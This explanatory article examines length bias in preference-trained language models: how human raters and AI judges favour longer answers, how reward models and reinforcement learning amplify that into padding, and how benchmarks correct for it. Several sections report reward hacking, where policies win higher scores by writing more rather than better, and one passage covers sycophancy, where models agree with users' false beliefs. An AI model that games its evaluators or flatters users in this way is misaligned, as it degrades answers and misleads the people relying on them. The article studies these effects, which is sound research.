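# Length bias in preference-tuned language models: removed, or only controlled for?

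## What is length bias, and what would removing it mean?

Length bias is a tendency to score a longer answer higher than its content warrants, or to write longer answers because of such scoring. The typical symptom is a long answer to a question that needs only a short one. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) asked several chat models "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" GPT-3.5-Turbo, a model from 2023, replied "Jupiter". Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-v3.2, all newer and far more capable, also named Jupiter but then added more information. DeepSeek's reply included a bulleted list with the planet's diameter, mass and composition, a note on the Great Red Spot, and a closing sentence that named Jupiter again.

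The added facts were correct, but the question did not call for them. Verbosity is text beyond what the request needs, so a long reply is not necessarily verbose. A guide to rewiring a lamp may need 600 words, and a 200-word version that leaves out a step is worse. Borisov and colleagues therefore compare each reply with a "minimal sufficient answer", the shortest one that is correct, clear and sufficient. A plain character count would not distinguish needed content from padding.

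Length bias means that a model writes extra text because the scoring of its replies favours longer ones. A wordy reply alone does not prove length bias, since the model may have learned from wordy examples or its developer may have wanted a chatty product.

Evidence for that charge dates from the early days of training on human preferences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) reported that its models had learned to write longer summaries, and that length could account for much of the apparent gain in quality. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among the remaining faults of InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the problem later became so common that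 several evaluation systems built length corrections into their scores.

### How preference training works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method behind most of this history. It has three steps, and InstructGPT is the standard example.

**Supervised fine-tuning.** After its first training on internet text, a language model only continues whatever text it receives. Developers then train it on example answers so that it learns to answer questions. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers from about 40 contractors. The later training steps start from the resulting model.

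**Preference pairs and the reward model.** The fine-tuned model now writes several answers to the same prompt, and a human rater says which are better. InstructGPT's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine yields 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two answers and a label for the preferred one. The developers train a reward model on these pairs. It is usually a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number, the answer's score.

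A formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, connects scores to choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of two gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice this means minimising −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), averaged over all the pairs.

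This formula has no term for length or quality. The reward model receives two texts and a label, and any feature that helps predict the label can raise the score. Suppose raters who see two equally good answers choose the longer one 60% of the time. A reward model that fits those choices has to score the longer answer higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points.

**Reinforcement learning.** In the last step the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a fresh set of prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), and the reward model scores each one. An algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No human reads these answers. What the algorithm tries to maximise is

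average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The second term is the KL penalty, named for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability the starting model gave it, averaged over the policy's own answers. If the policy has not changed, the penalty is zero. Stiennon and colleagues include it to deter the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. A reward model's scores mean little for text unlike its training data.

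The number β sets the price of moving away. For a given reward, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the policy that maximises this objective as

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

The 0.41-point gap from the example multiplies the odds of the longer answer by 1.5 when β is 1, matching the raters' 60-to-40 preference, and by about 58 when β is 0.1. Real training runs only approximate this optimum, but a mild preference among raters can become a strong one in the policy. The KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point but does not specifically target length.

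Rafailov and colleagues also introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones, measured against the starting model, so if the preferred answers tend to be longer, the policy can learn to favour length directly from the pairs.

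According to Lambert, preference training is now one of several training stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Many models also write reasoning text before the final answer. Both developments make it harder to explain why a released model writes as much as it does, and reasoning text has to be counted separately from the answer.

### AI judges and win rates

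After training a policy, developers need to know whether it has improved. Open-ended requests usually have no answer key, so evaluation also relies on comparisons. The basic measure is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a model's answer is preferred to a fixed baseline model's. Ouyang and colleagues reported that raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to the original GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons.

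Human comparisons are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) studied a substitute, the AI judge, which is a language model that picks the better of two answers to a question or grades a single answer. GPT-4 in this role agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with one another. The paper also introduced Chatbot Arena, a public site where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply.

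AlpacaEval, a widely used benchmark, uses an AI judge to compute a model's win rate. In the version that *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes, the tested model and a GPT-4 Turbo baseline both answer 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%.

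Zheng and colleagues warned that a judge may favour a longer answer even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate. If it does, a model can rank higher by writing more.

### The four places where the bias can sit

Length bias can therefore occur in the rater, the reward, the policy's answers or the published score. These biases need not change together, though people often speak of "the" length bias of a model or benchmark as if they did.

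A rater has length bias if they tend to pick the longer of two equally good answers. An AI judge is a rater when developers use it to label preference pairs, and judges differ a good deal in this bias. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three AI judges favoured padded answers, Claude leaned towards shorter ones, and GPT-4o was close to neutral. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports almost no verbosity bias in any of 21 judges on one benchmark, but cautions against generalising from that setting. Even if a judge were perfectly neutral, reward models trained on other raters' labels could still be biased.

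The reward has length bias when scores rise with length by more than the content justifies. Balancing the preference data by length does not always remove this bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) removed pairs from three preference datasets until preferred answers were longer than rejected ones about as often as they were shorter, by similar margins. The correlation between reward and length fell to around zero on two of the datasets, but only from 0.67 to 0.62 on the third, which contains machine-generated dialogues.

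In the policy, length bias appears as longer responses, which the scoring has encouraged. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) included experiments with preference training on Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba. Under a standard algorithm, the model's average response on one benchmark grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). With a reward rescaled to account for length, the average ended at 1,178. In this case, changing the reward changed the policy's behavior because the researchers trained the policy against the new reward.

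A published score is biased by length when a model ranks higher for writing more. Stiennon and colleagues give an early example of correcting the score without changing the models' summaries. Controlling for length lowered the rate at which people preferred these summaries to human-written ones by about five percentage points, though the larger model's summaries were still preferred about 65% of the time.

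Suppose a company trains a model that answers a typical question in 120 words. The baseline on a public leaderboard answers in 40 words, with equally good content. The leaderboard's AI judge tends to pick longer answers, so the company's model has a win rate of 65%. The table shows the effect of a single correction without any retraining.

| Correction | Raters choosing the padded answer | Reward gap in its favour | Words the model writes | Published win rate |
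|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.41 | 120 | 65% |
| Raters learn to disregard padding | 50% | 0.41 | 120 | 65% |
| Developers take length out of the reward | 60% | 0 | 120 | 65% |
| A standing instruction tells the model to be brief | 60% | 0.41 | 40 | 50% |
| The leaderboard adjusts for length | 60% | 0.41 | 120 | 50% |

Better raters help users only after the company has collected new labels, fitted a new reward model and trained a new policy. A corrected reward helps only after the next round of training. The standing instruction works immediately, but the reward is still higher for longer answers, so another round of training on that reward could bring the extra words back.

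### Two meanings of a solved problem

The last two rows of the table have the same published win rate, 50%. In one, the model has stopped padding its answers, while in the other it writes the same 120 words as before and a statistician has worked out how much of its lead came from them. The leaderboard alone doesn't show which of these happened.

"Removed" means that the model by default no longer adds text that does not help. The default matters because most users do not ask for a shorter answer, though nearly any chat model will give one if they do. Answers can still be long when the extra text helps. If a model leaves out a needed warning to save 30 words, that is overcorrection, meaning the fix favours short answers even when they are worse.

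Controlling for length bias means adjusting a score to discount the extra text, which the model still writes. The best-known example is the length-controlled win rate of Dubois and colleagues, which uses a statistical model to estimate what the win rate would have been if both models' answers had been equally long.

Controlling for length is reasonable, because anyone comparing models on content has to keep padding out of the comparison, and a leaderboard cannot retrain the models it ranks. Doing so may also lead indirectly to removing the bias. Lambert argues that length corrections changed the incentives, because developers could no longer beat a leading model on these benchmarks just by making their own wordier. Finding out whether developers then trained models to write less requires evidence beyond corrected scores.

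Showing that length bias has been removed requires comparing what a released model writes, when nobody has asked it to be brief, with what the request needed. A corrected reward model is weaker evidence than it looks. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reward Bias Substitution* that scores on a fixed set of test answers cannot distinguish a reward model that has lost a bias from one that has exchanged it for another or been overcorrected. The difference appears only in what a policy writes after training against that reward model.

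## Do people and AI judges prefer longer answers, and is that a mistake?

People tend to prefer longer answers, usually by a modest margin. AI judges vary more, with some favouring padded answers heavily and others barely or not at all. Whether either group is making a mistake depends on what the extra words contain, but in most studies of raters, length and content change together.

### Human raters

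Stiennon and colleagues took some of the earliest careful measurements of this preference. They hired labelers to compare summaries of Reddit posts and collected 64,832 comparisons. To rule out differences between models, they measured how often labelers picked the longer of two summaries by the same model. On Reddit posts, where summaries had to stay under 48 tokens, labelers picked the longer one 54% to 57% of the time, depending on the model. On news articles, which had longer summaries, they picked it 62% of the time.

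A tilt of a few percentage points matters more when one side is consistently longer. The models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries than the people they were competing with, so Stiennon and colleagues fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry formula with a length term:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(a − b + γ × log(length of A / length of B)).

Here a and b are the strengths of the models that wrote the two summaries, and γ is the effect of length. After fitting these numbers to the labelers' choices, the researchers set the length term to zero to estimate how the models would compare if their summaries were equally long. This calculation produced the drop of about five percentage points described earlier. Length also explained about a third of the lead that the larger feedback-trained model had over a model of the same size trained only on examples.

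The labelers were less likely to prefer an improved summary when the improvement made it shorter. Some of them edited summaries to improve them, and others compared each edited version with the original without knowing which was which. They preferred the edited version 89% of the time when it was longer and 76% when it was shorter. Part of that gap may be justified, since adding a missing fact can improve a summary more than trimming a phrase does.

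In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether length could make up for errors. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 versions, which differed in length (about 100 words or about 50), factual accuracy and quality of English. They edited answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions. Pairing each question's 12 versions in both orders gave 5,280 comparisons. The raters were 377 crowd workers and two AI judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Twenty experts, each with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

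Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system from chess. The gap between two ratings gives an expected score, with a tie counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points, for example, gives an expected score of 64%. The table shows the expected score, calculated from their ratings, of a 100-word answer against a correct 50-word answer.

| The 100-word answer contains | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
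|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |
| About three minor factual errors | 59% | 49% | 65% | 68% |
| About three major factual errors | 58% | 31% | 21% | 40% |

Crowd workers slightly preferred a long answer with major errors to a correct short one. One such long answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day to deal with stress. Experts and both AI judges usually chose the correct short answer over a long one with major errors, but the AI judges still favoured the long answer when its errors were minor.

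These figures probably overstate any preference for length itself. The criteria Wu and Aji gave their raters included "level of detail", and a correct 50-word answer is likely to make fewer points than a correct 100-word one. The expert figures are also rough, because each version appeared in only a few dozen of the experts' comparisons.

The instructions given to labelers can affect whether they prefer longer answers. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI researchers told labelers to treat each summary's length as a budget and to say which summary had used its budget better. The researchers found that length had no significant effect on the ratings. They also capped the length of the summaries, which may have contributed to this result.

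People who use a chatbot for their own purposes have no such instructions. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) covers verified users of the company's own chat application. The application sometimes offers two replies from unnamed models, and the user picks one or calls them both good or both bad. A reply 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and a reply 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Ties make up part of the remainder. These are extreme cases, since 2,000 tokens is roughly 1,500 words, and Scale AI does not state in the text how many comparisons these figures are based on.

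The raw figures could also mislead if better models happen to write more. Scale AI therefore fitted a formula much like the one above, with terms for length, loading time and the amount of Markdown (formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type). Users still favoured longer replies after controlling for which models wrote them. When Scale AI corrected for length alone, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth.

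Users also favoured replies that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may associate a longer wait with a more thorough answer, but warns that factors missing from the formula could explain the pattern. The same caution applies to length, because a positive coefficient shows that longer replies win more often, but not whether users preferred the length itself or something that came with it. These users are also not typical of the public, as about 89% have at least some college education and their median age is 31.

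### AI judges

In an early test of padding, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and placed the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the answer with both lists. All the judges were prone to this, though GPT-4 failed far less often than the others. The same judges correctly called a tie between two identical answers, but repeating the list in different words could make them prefer the longer answer.

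Although GPT-4 resisted this trick, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) found that it preferred longer answers more than humans did. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), AI debaters wrote arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words for GPT-4's successor, GPT-4 Turbo, to judge. The debaters' ratings rose with the word count, and the judge favoured longer arguments over shorter, more truthful ones.

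Later AI judges differ in whether they favor longer or shorter answers. *Judging the Judges* tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 50 pairs of answers, where the longer answer elaborated on the shorter one without adding facts. The shorter answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter, so a judge that always called a tie would score zero. The table gives the scores under three ways of asking.

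| Judge | Minimal prompt | Step-by-step analysis | Analysis plus scoring criteria, in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 |

With a minimal prompt, Llama chose the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one, while Claude chose the shorter answer six more times than the longer one. The difference between the two judges is large, but a margin of six in 50 pairs is weak evidence that Claude prefers shorter answers, and under both of the more elaborate prompts it chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. GPT-4o went from neutral to a clear preference for longer answers. A judge's length bias therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

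Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the 50 pairs, and in 16 of them its "expanded" version was shorter than the original. The scoring uses actual lengths, so the longer answer is still labeled correctly. But in those 16 pairs, the longer answer is the original.

Some of the judges with near-zero scores in *Reliability without Validity* are newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. On MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions, the largest score was 0.010, and 17 of the 21 judges scored below 0.005. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table, because this audit used a single set of judging instructions and one fixed way of measuring length differences, while the elaborated pairs deliberately show a judge padded answers.

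How much a preference for length affects a ranking depends on how close the competitors are. *AudioJudge* (2025) examined models that judge spoken answers and found that, when two answers had equal ratings but different lengths, every judge significantly favoured the longer one. These ties made up only about 20% of the data, and the bias did not help any particular system, so the order of the systems did not change. If one model had been consistently wordier than the rest, the same bias could have raised its rank.

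### The case for preferring the longer answer

A preference for length can look worse in the statistics than it does when the texts are examined. Stiennon and colleagues found that labelers gave the first three sentences of a news article an average of 6.23 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.54 for the human-written highlights. The three sentences were about 50% longer. Adjusting for length lowered their score to 5.68, which removed most of the lead and might suggest that labelers had only rewarded the extra text.

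The researchers then read a sample of 143 of these judgments. In 20 of them, labelers had preferred the three sentences by three points or more. The highlights left out a key point of the article in 13 of those 20 cases and included information that was not in the article in 10. The labelers had good reasons for their choices, which a statistical adjustment for length does not take into account.

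Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, offer a general account of why longer answers win. They propose that the quality a rater sees in an answer has two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass.

Desirability is the probability that the rater accepts the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, given the question. Hu and colleagues measure it with conditional entropy, a quantity from information theory. Information mass usually grows with length, but repeating a paragraph adds none.

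One test of the idea used the 805 AlpacaEval instructions. GPT-4 wrote answers under a range of prompts, then judged them against its own standard answers. Repeating the whole answer three times pushed the win rate below 50%, the rate for an unchanged answer. So did asking for lengthy answers full of broad, unrelated details. Asking for a comprehensive answer raised the win rate to 66%, and asking for a brief one cut it to 16%.

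The win rate also stopped rising with length once answers became very long. When Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for answers in set length ranges, those averaging 146 words had a win rate of 21% against standard answers averaging 364 words. The win rate rose to 71% for answers averaging 708 words, then fell to 67% at 913 words, even though information mass kept rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to lower desirability, for example because very long answers become less consistent.

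Human raters agreed with much of this. The 25 participants all worked in technology and knew language models well. They preferred the brief answers in only 11% of comparisons and the detailed ones in 62%, penalizing brevity more than the AI judge did. If Hu and colleagues are right, a rater who picks the longer answer is often picking the one with more information, and the word "bias" is misleading for that part of the preference.

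Their account has a gap, though, because information mass includes information the reader doesn't need. DeepSeek's answer about the largest planet contained far more information than the single word "Jupiter", but the person asking had no use for most of it. A side-by-side comparison may even encourage raters to reward the extra information, because the longer answer makes the shorter one look incomplete.

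The experiments also do not rule out a separate preference for length. Ruling it out would require comparing two answers that contain the same information and are equally desirable but differ in length. Tripling an answer by repeating it comes close, but the obvious repetition also makes the answer less desirable.

### Padding that wins without adding content

Subtler padding is a better test, and some judges fail it. The reworded lists of Zheng and colleagues added nothing, and the elaborated answers that Llama and the two Gemini models favoured added no facts. One could argue that some preference for elaboration is justified because it makes an answer easier to follow, but a preference for answers that repeat the same list is much harder to defend.

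Another way to look for mistakes is to rate each quality separately. Wu and Aji asked raters to judge accuracy, helpfulness and language one at a time. With GPT-4 as the judge, a correct long answer had an expected score of 90% on helpfulness against a correct short one, but only 56% on accuracy. This is roughly what we would hope for, since both answers were correct and the longer one gave more detail. But the long answer also had an expected score of 78% on language, although neither answer had deliberate mistakes in its English.

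The human experts judged accuracy less well than GPT-4 did. Their ratings imply a score of 69% for the longer of two correct answers. Unless the longer answers were more accurate in some way that Wu and Aji's own review missed, the two should have tied, and the experts let a good impression of the longer answer affect their accuracy ratings even though they had been asked to consider accuracy alone.

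Borisov and colleagues describe research from 2025 in which models often used more words than necessary even when told to be concise. The wordy answers were often less accurate than the concise ones, and they tended to appear where the model showed signs of uncertainty. A rater who treats length as a mark of thoroughness will therefore sometimes reward a model for hedging.

Hu and colleagues give an example of an AI judge wrongly preferring a longer answer. The instruction was to decide whether a tweet was offensive, which calls for a yes or no and perhaps a sentence of explanation. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred an answer that discussed context, language and cultural norms for several hundred words, while human raters preferred a much shorter one.

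### What a correction needs to keep

The length term γ in a formula like Stiennon and colleagues' rises whether longer summaries win because they include the key point or because their length impresses labelers. Setting γ to zero removes both effects, and its fitted value doesn't show how much of the preference for length was justified.

In Hu and colleagues' study, people preferred GPT-4's brief answers in 11% of comparisons, but the length-controlled win rate for the same answers was 35%. When the prompt asked for detail, relevance and sound logic, people preferred the answers in 67% of comparisons, but the length-controlled win rate was 49%. Hu and colleagues treat these gaps as errors in the length-controlled score. That goes too far, because the score estimates what would happen at equal length, and because human preferences may themselves include some length bias. Still, people in the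 study saw a large difference in quality between the two sets of answers, and the length correction removed most of it.

Their alternative, a benchmark called AdapAlpaca, matches lengths before the comparison instead of adjusting the result afterwards. GPT-4 wrote five sets of reference answers, from 0–200 words up to 800–1,000 words, and each tested answer is compared with a reference from its own range. On three sets of GPT-4 answers, the AI judge's win rates came within about a percentage point of the human ones. But the ranges are wide enough that a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference, which may be one reason the brief answers won only about 30% of their comparisons. Matching lengths also doesn't show whether 700 words were too many, because a padded answer is compared with a reference of similar length.

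AdapAlpaca helps separate gains in quality from gains in length. Hu and colleagues applied it to Tülu 2, a family of open models available with and without DPO training. For the largest model, DPO increased the average answer from 184 words to 267 and raised the model's ordinary AlpacaEval win rate by 8.3 points. Against references of matched length, the gain was 7.0 points, so most of the improvement did not depend on comparing a longer answer with a shorter one.

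To test whether a correction has removed the right part of the preference for length, researchers need pairs in which they already know whether the extra words add anything useful. *Judging the Judges* includes 25 such pairs in addition to the padded ones. Each sets a complete answer, averaging 485 words, against the same answer cut to about 40% of its length. With the minimal prompt, all five judges chose the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro could therefore recognise missing content, even though they also rewarded padding. A good correction would bring their scores on the padded pairs close to zero without changing their choices on the shortened pairs. A penalty on every extra word could stop them rewarding padding but also make them prefer answers with more than half the content missing.

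## How did training turn a mild preference into much longer answers?

Training amplified the preference in two stages. Reward models learned a stronger link between length and quality than their preference data contained, and reinforcement learning then pushed the policy towards answers the reward models scored highly. The most detailed evidence comes from *A Long Way to Go*, which Singhal and colleagues released in October 2023. Most research on training models to be helpful was then reporting that answers got both better and longer, and they asked how much of the improvement was only added length.

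The experiments trained LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta, on three public datasets. WebGPT has about 19,600 comparisons in which human raters chose between two answers to an open-ended question. Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the Stack Exchange forums, and the answer with more upvotes counts as preferred. RLCD has 40,000 pairs of dialogue replies written by a language model. The rejected reply in each pair came from a prompt to be unhelpful, so the pairs needed no human labels.

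| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after reinforcement learning | 230 | 257 | 94 |

The researchers sampled eight answers to each of many prompts, correlated length with reward within each prompt, and averaged the correlations. A correlation of 0.72 is high for a score that is supposed to measure helpfulness.

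WebGPT, the dataset with the mildest preference for length, produced the strongest correlation and the largest growth. Three datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but the imbalance in the labels doesn't by itself determine how much longer the answers become. The growth on Stack is also larger than measured, because the researchers cut off every answer at about 256 tokens. The average was 257, so nearly all the answers hit the limit.

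One WebGPT question is why adults don't roll out of bed. Before reinforcement learning, the model answered in one sentence about muscle memory. Afterwards it wrote a paragraph that also covered discomfort, the risk of injury, people who like to stay in one position, and medical conditions that cause movement at night.

### Separating length from other improvements

A policy can raise its average reward by writing better answers of the same length or by writing longer ones. Singhal and colleagues separated the two with a measure they call non-length reward gain. They sorted answers from before and after training into 20-token length bands and measured the change in average reward within each band. They averaged these changes, giving more weight to bands with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain in reward.

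Here is a small invented example, with 100 answers from before training and 100 from after.

| Length band | Answers before | Answers after | Average reward before | Average reward after | Change within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81–100 tokens | 60 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
| 101–120 tokens | 30 | 30 | 2.0 | 2.1 | +0.1 |
| 121–140 tokens | 10 | 60 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |

The average reward over all answers rises from 1.50 to 2.55, a gain of 1.05. The three bands hold 35%, 30% and 35% of the 200 answers, so the weighted change within bands is 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0 = 0.10. Comparing answers of similar length therefore leaves only about 10% of the gain. The rest comes from answers moving into longer bands, where rewards were already higher.

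In the real experiments, the share of the reward gain that length did not explain was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. Nearly all of the WebGPT policy's higher reward came from writing longer answers. The higher share on Stack may partly reflect the length limit, since answers already close to it could not get much longer. Singhal and colleagues also suggest that technical questions require a policy to improve in other ways.

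Even when the share is 2%, the other 98% can include real improvements as well as padding. One WebGPT question asks which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The original model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The trained model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then went through all the other options at length. The measure can't separate the correction from the extra text, because both are part of the same longer answer.

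### A reward based only on length

The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that ignored everything but length:

reward = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target length. If L is 200 tokens, an answer of 200 tokens gets a reward of 1 and an answer of 100 tokens gets 0.5, whatever they contain. Answers longer than the target also lose reward.

The researchers compared answers using a panel of 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models. On WebGPT, the panel preferred answers from the policy trained on length alone to the original model's in 56% of comparisons, and answers from the policy trained on the learned reward in 58%. Across the three datasets, rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary RLHF.

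One explanation is that the original model may have been able to answer questions more fully than it did in 100 tokens, and a reward for length would encourage it to do so. The other is that the AI judges favored long answers, as several studies have found of GPT-4, one of the models behind the panel. The experiment can't separate the two. Under either explanation, the learned reward, built from thousands of human comparisons, gave the policy little beyond what a word count could have provided.

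### Why reward models exaggerate length

The reward models in these experiments were not very accurate. On pairs held out from training, they picked the preferred answer 62% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Always picking the longer answer would have been right for 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, only slightly less often than the reward model. Preferences are hard to predict partly because people often disagree about which of two reasonable answers is better.

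To see what the reward models were learning, Singhal and colleagues tracked each training pair over several passes through the data. They defined the model's confidence as the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For most pairs this difference stayed near zero, so the model had learned almost nothing that separated the two answers. It was confident about only a small share of pairs, and in most of those the preferred answer was longer. When the model scored the rejected answer much higher, the rejected answer was usually the longer one.

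Singhal and colleagues propose that reward models struggle to learn subtler qualities from most pairs and so rely on a few easy pairs, where length predicts the label. A dataset can contain such pairs even when longer answers win only slightly more than half the time overall. Suppose the longer answer wins half the time in 800 of 1,000 pairs and 80% of the time in the other 200. It then wins 56% of the time overall, about the same as in WebGPT. A reward model that finds no other pattern in the 800 pairs will learn mainly from the 200.

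This account fits the results, but it is partly circular. The researchers identified the easy pairs by the reward model's own confidence, and a model that has already learned to favour length will be confident about pairs where the longer answer was preferred. They also tested the idea by training new reward models on only the low-confidence pairs, about half the data. If a few easy pairs were the whole cause, removing them should have solved the problem. On RLCD, however, the policy trained with the new reward model averaged 97 tokens, compared with 94 under the standard one. Length may still have been the easiest thing to learn from the remaining pairs.

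Later reward models show a similar gap between human preferences and what the model learns. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, while trying to keep the other content the same. Across five features, exaggeration had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences, meaning people slightly disliked it, and +0.36 with the reward model's preferences. These averages cover more than length, and the people in this test had not labelled the training data, but the reward model still relied on surface features in a way that human readers did not.

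Imbalances in the preference data do not always explain what a policy learns. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained policies with Google's T5 and PaLM 2 models. In their summarization data, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones, but reinforcement learning doubled the length of the policy's summaries. In a separate dialogue dataset, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers used a list format. After training with most of the reward models they tried, about half of the policy's answers did.

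Eisenstein and colleagues attribute this to how reward models score unfamiliar text. As the policy changes, it begins to write answers unlike any in the preference data, and the reward model has to extrapolate. They tried averaging the scores of five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained language model, hoping the errors would cancel out. All five scored the longer summaries higher, so the average did too.

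### How reinforcement learning multiplies the difference

Even a reward model that reproduced the raters' preference exactly could lead to much longer answers, as the earlier example of a 60% preference showed. WebGPT's milder 55.7% preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.23 points. Singhal and colleagues normally set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.04. At that setting, the ideal policy would multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300. With β tripled to 0.12, it would still multiply them by nearly 7. Real training does not reach this ideal, and the calculation assumes that the two answers differ in nothing else that affects the reward.

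A more general formula comes from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. They were studying why models agree with users' false beliefs, but their theorem applies to any measurable feature of an answer that stays within fixed limits, including length when answers have a maximum. For a small amount of optimisation,

change in average length ≈ (1/β) × Cov(length, reward).

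The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers to a prompt, equals the correlation between length and reward multiplied by their standard deviations. Suppose the correlation is 0.72, as on WebGPT, and the standard deviations are 40 tokens for length and 0.5 points for reward. The covariance is then 14.4, so the average answer grows by about 14 tokens when β is 1 and by about 72 when β is 0.2. The approximation becomes unreliable with stronger optimisation, but the average answer clearly gets longer.

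The formula also shows why correlation alone doesn't predict how much answers will grow. The same correlation produces more growth when the starting model's answers vary widely in length than when they are all about the same length, because there are more long answers for training to favour.

Length is also easy to exploit because writing another paragraph can raise the reward on almost any prompt, whereas adding a particular fact raises it only where that fact is relevant. A policy trained on thousands of different prompts therefore gets a consistent push towards length, while the pushes towards better content differ from one prompt to the next.

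Shapira and colleagues used sycophancy to test whether selecting for higher reward moves answers in the direction the reward favours. They divided prompts by whether a reward model scored agreement with the user's mistake above a correction, then sampled several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of samples grew, agreement became more common on prompts where the reward model scored it higher and less common on the others. The same principle implies that a reward that favours short answers should make a policy write less, or at least not more. Singhal and colleagues found an example when they trained a reward model for harmlessness, where a brief refusal is often the preferred answer. The correlation between reward and length was about −0.3, and training on that reward did not make answers longer.

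### Trying to stop the growth

Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to stop answers growing. Some changed reinforcement learning and left the reward model alone:

- **A stronger KL penalty** raised β from 0.04 to 0.12, to keep the policy closer to the original model and therefore to its original length.
- **A length penalty** adjusted the reward by σ × (1 − length/N), where N was roughly the original model's average length and σ tracked the spread of recent rewards. Answers longer than N lost reward.
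- **Omitting long answers** meant that answers above a length limit could not influence training.
- **Reward scaling** subtracted a running average from the rewards and divided by their spread, a common way to stabilise training.

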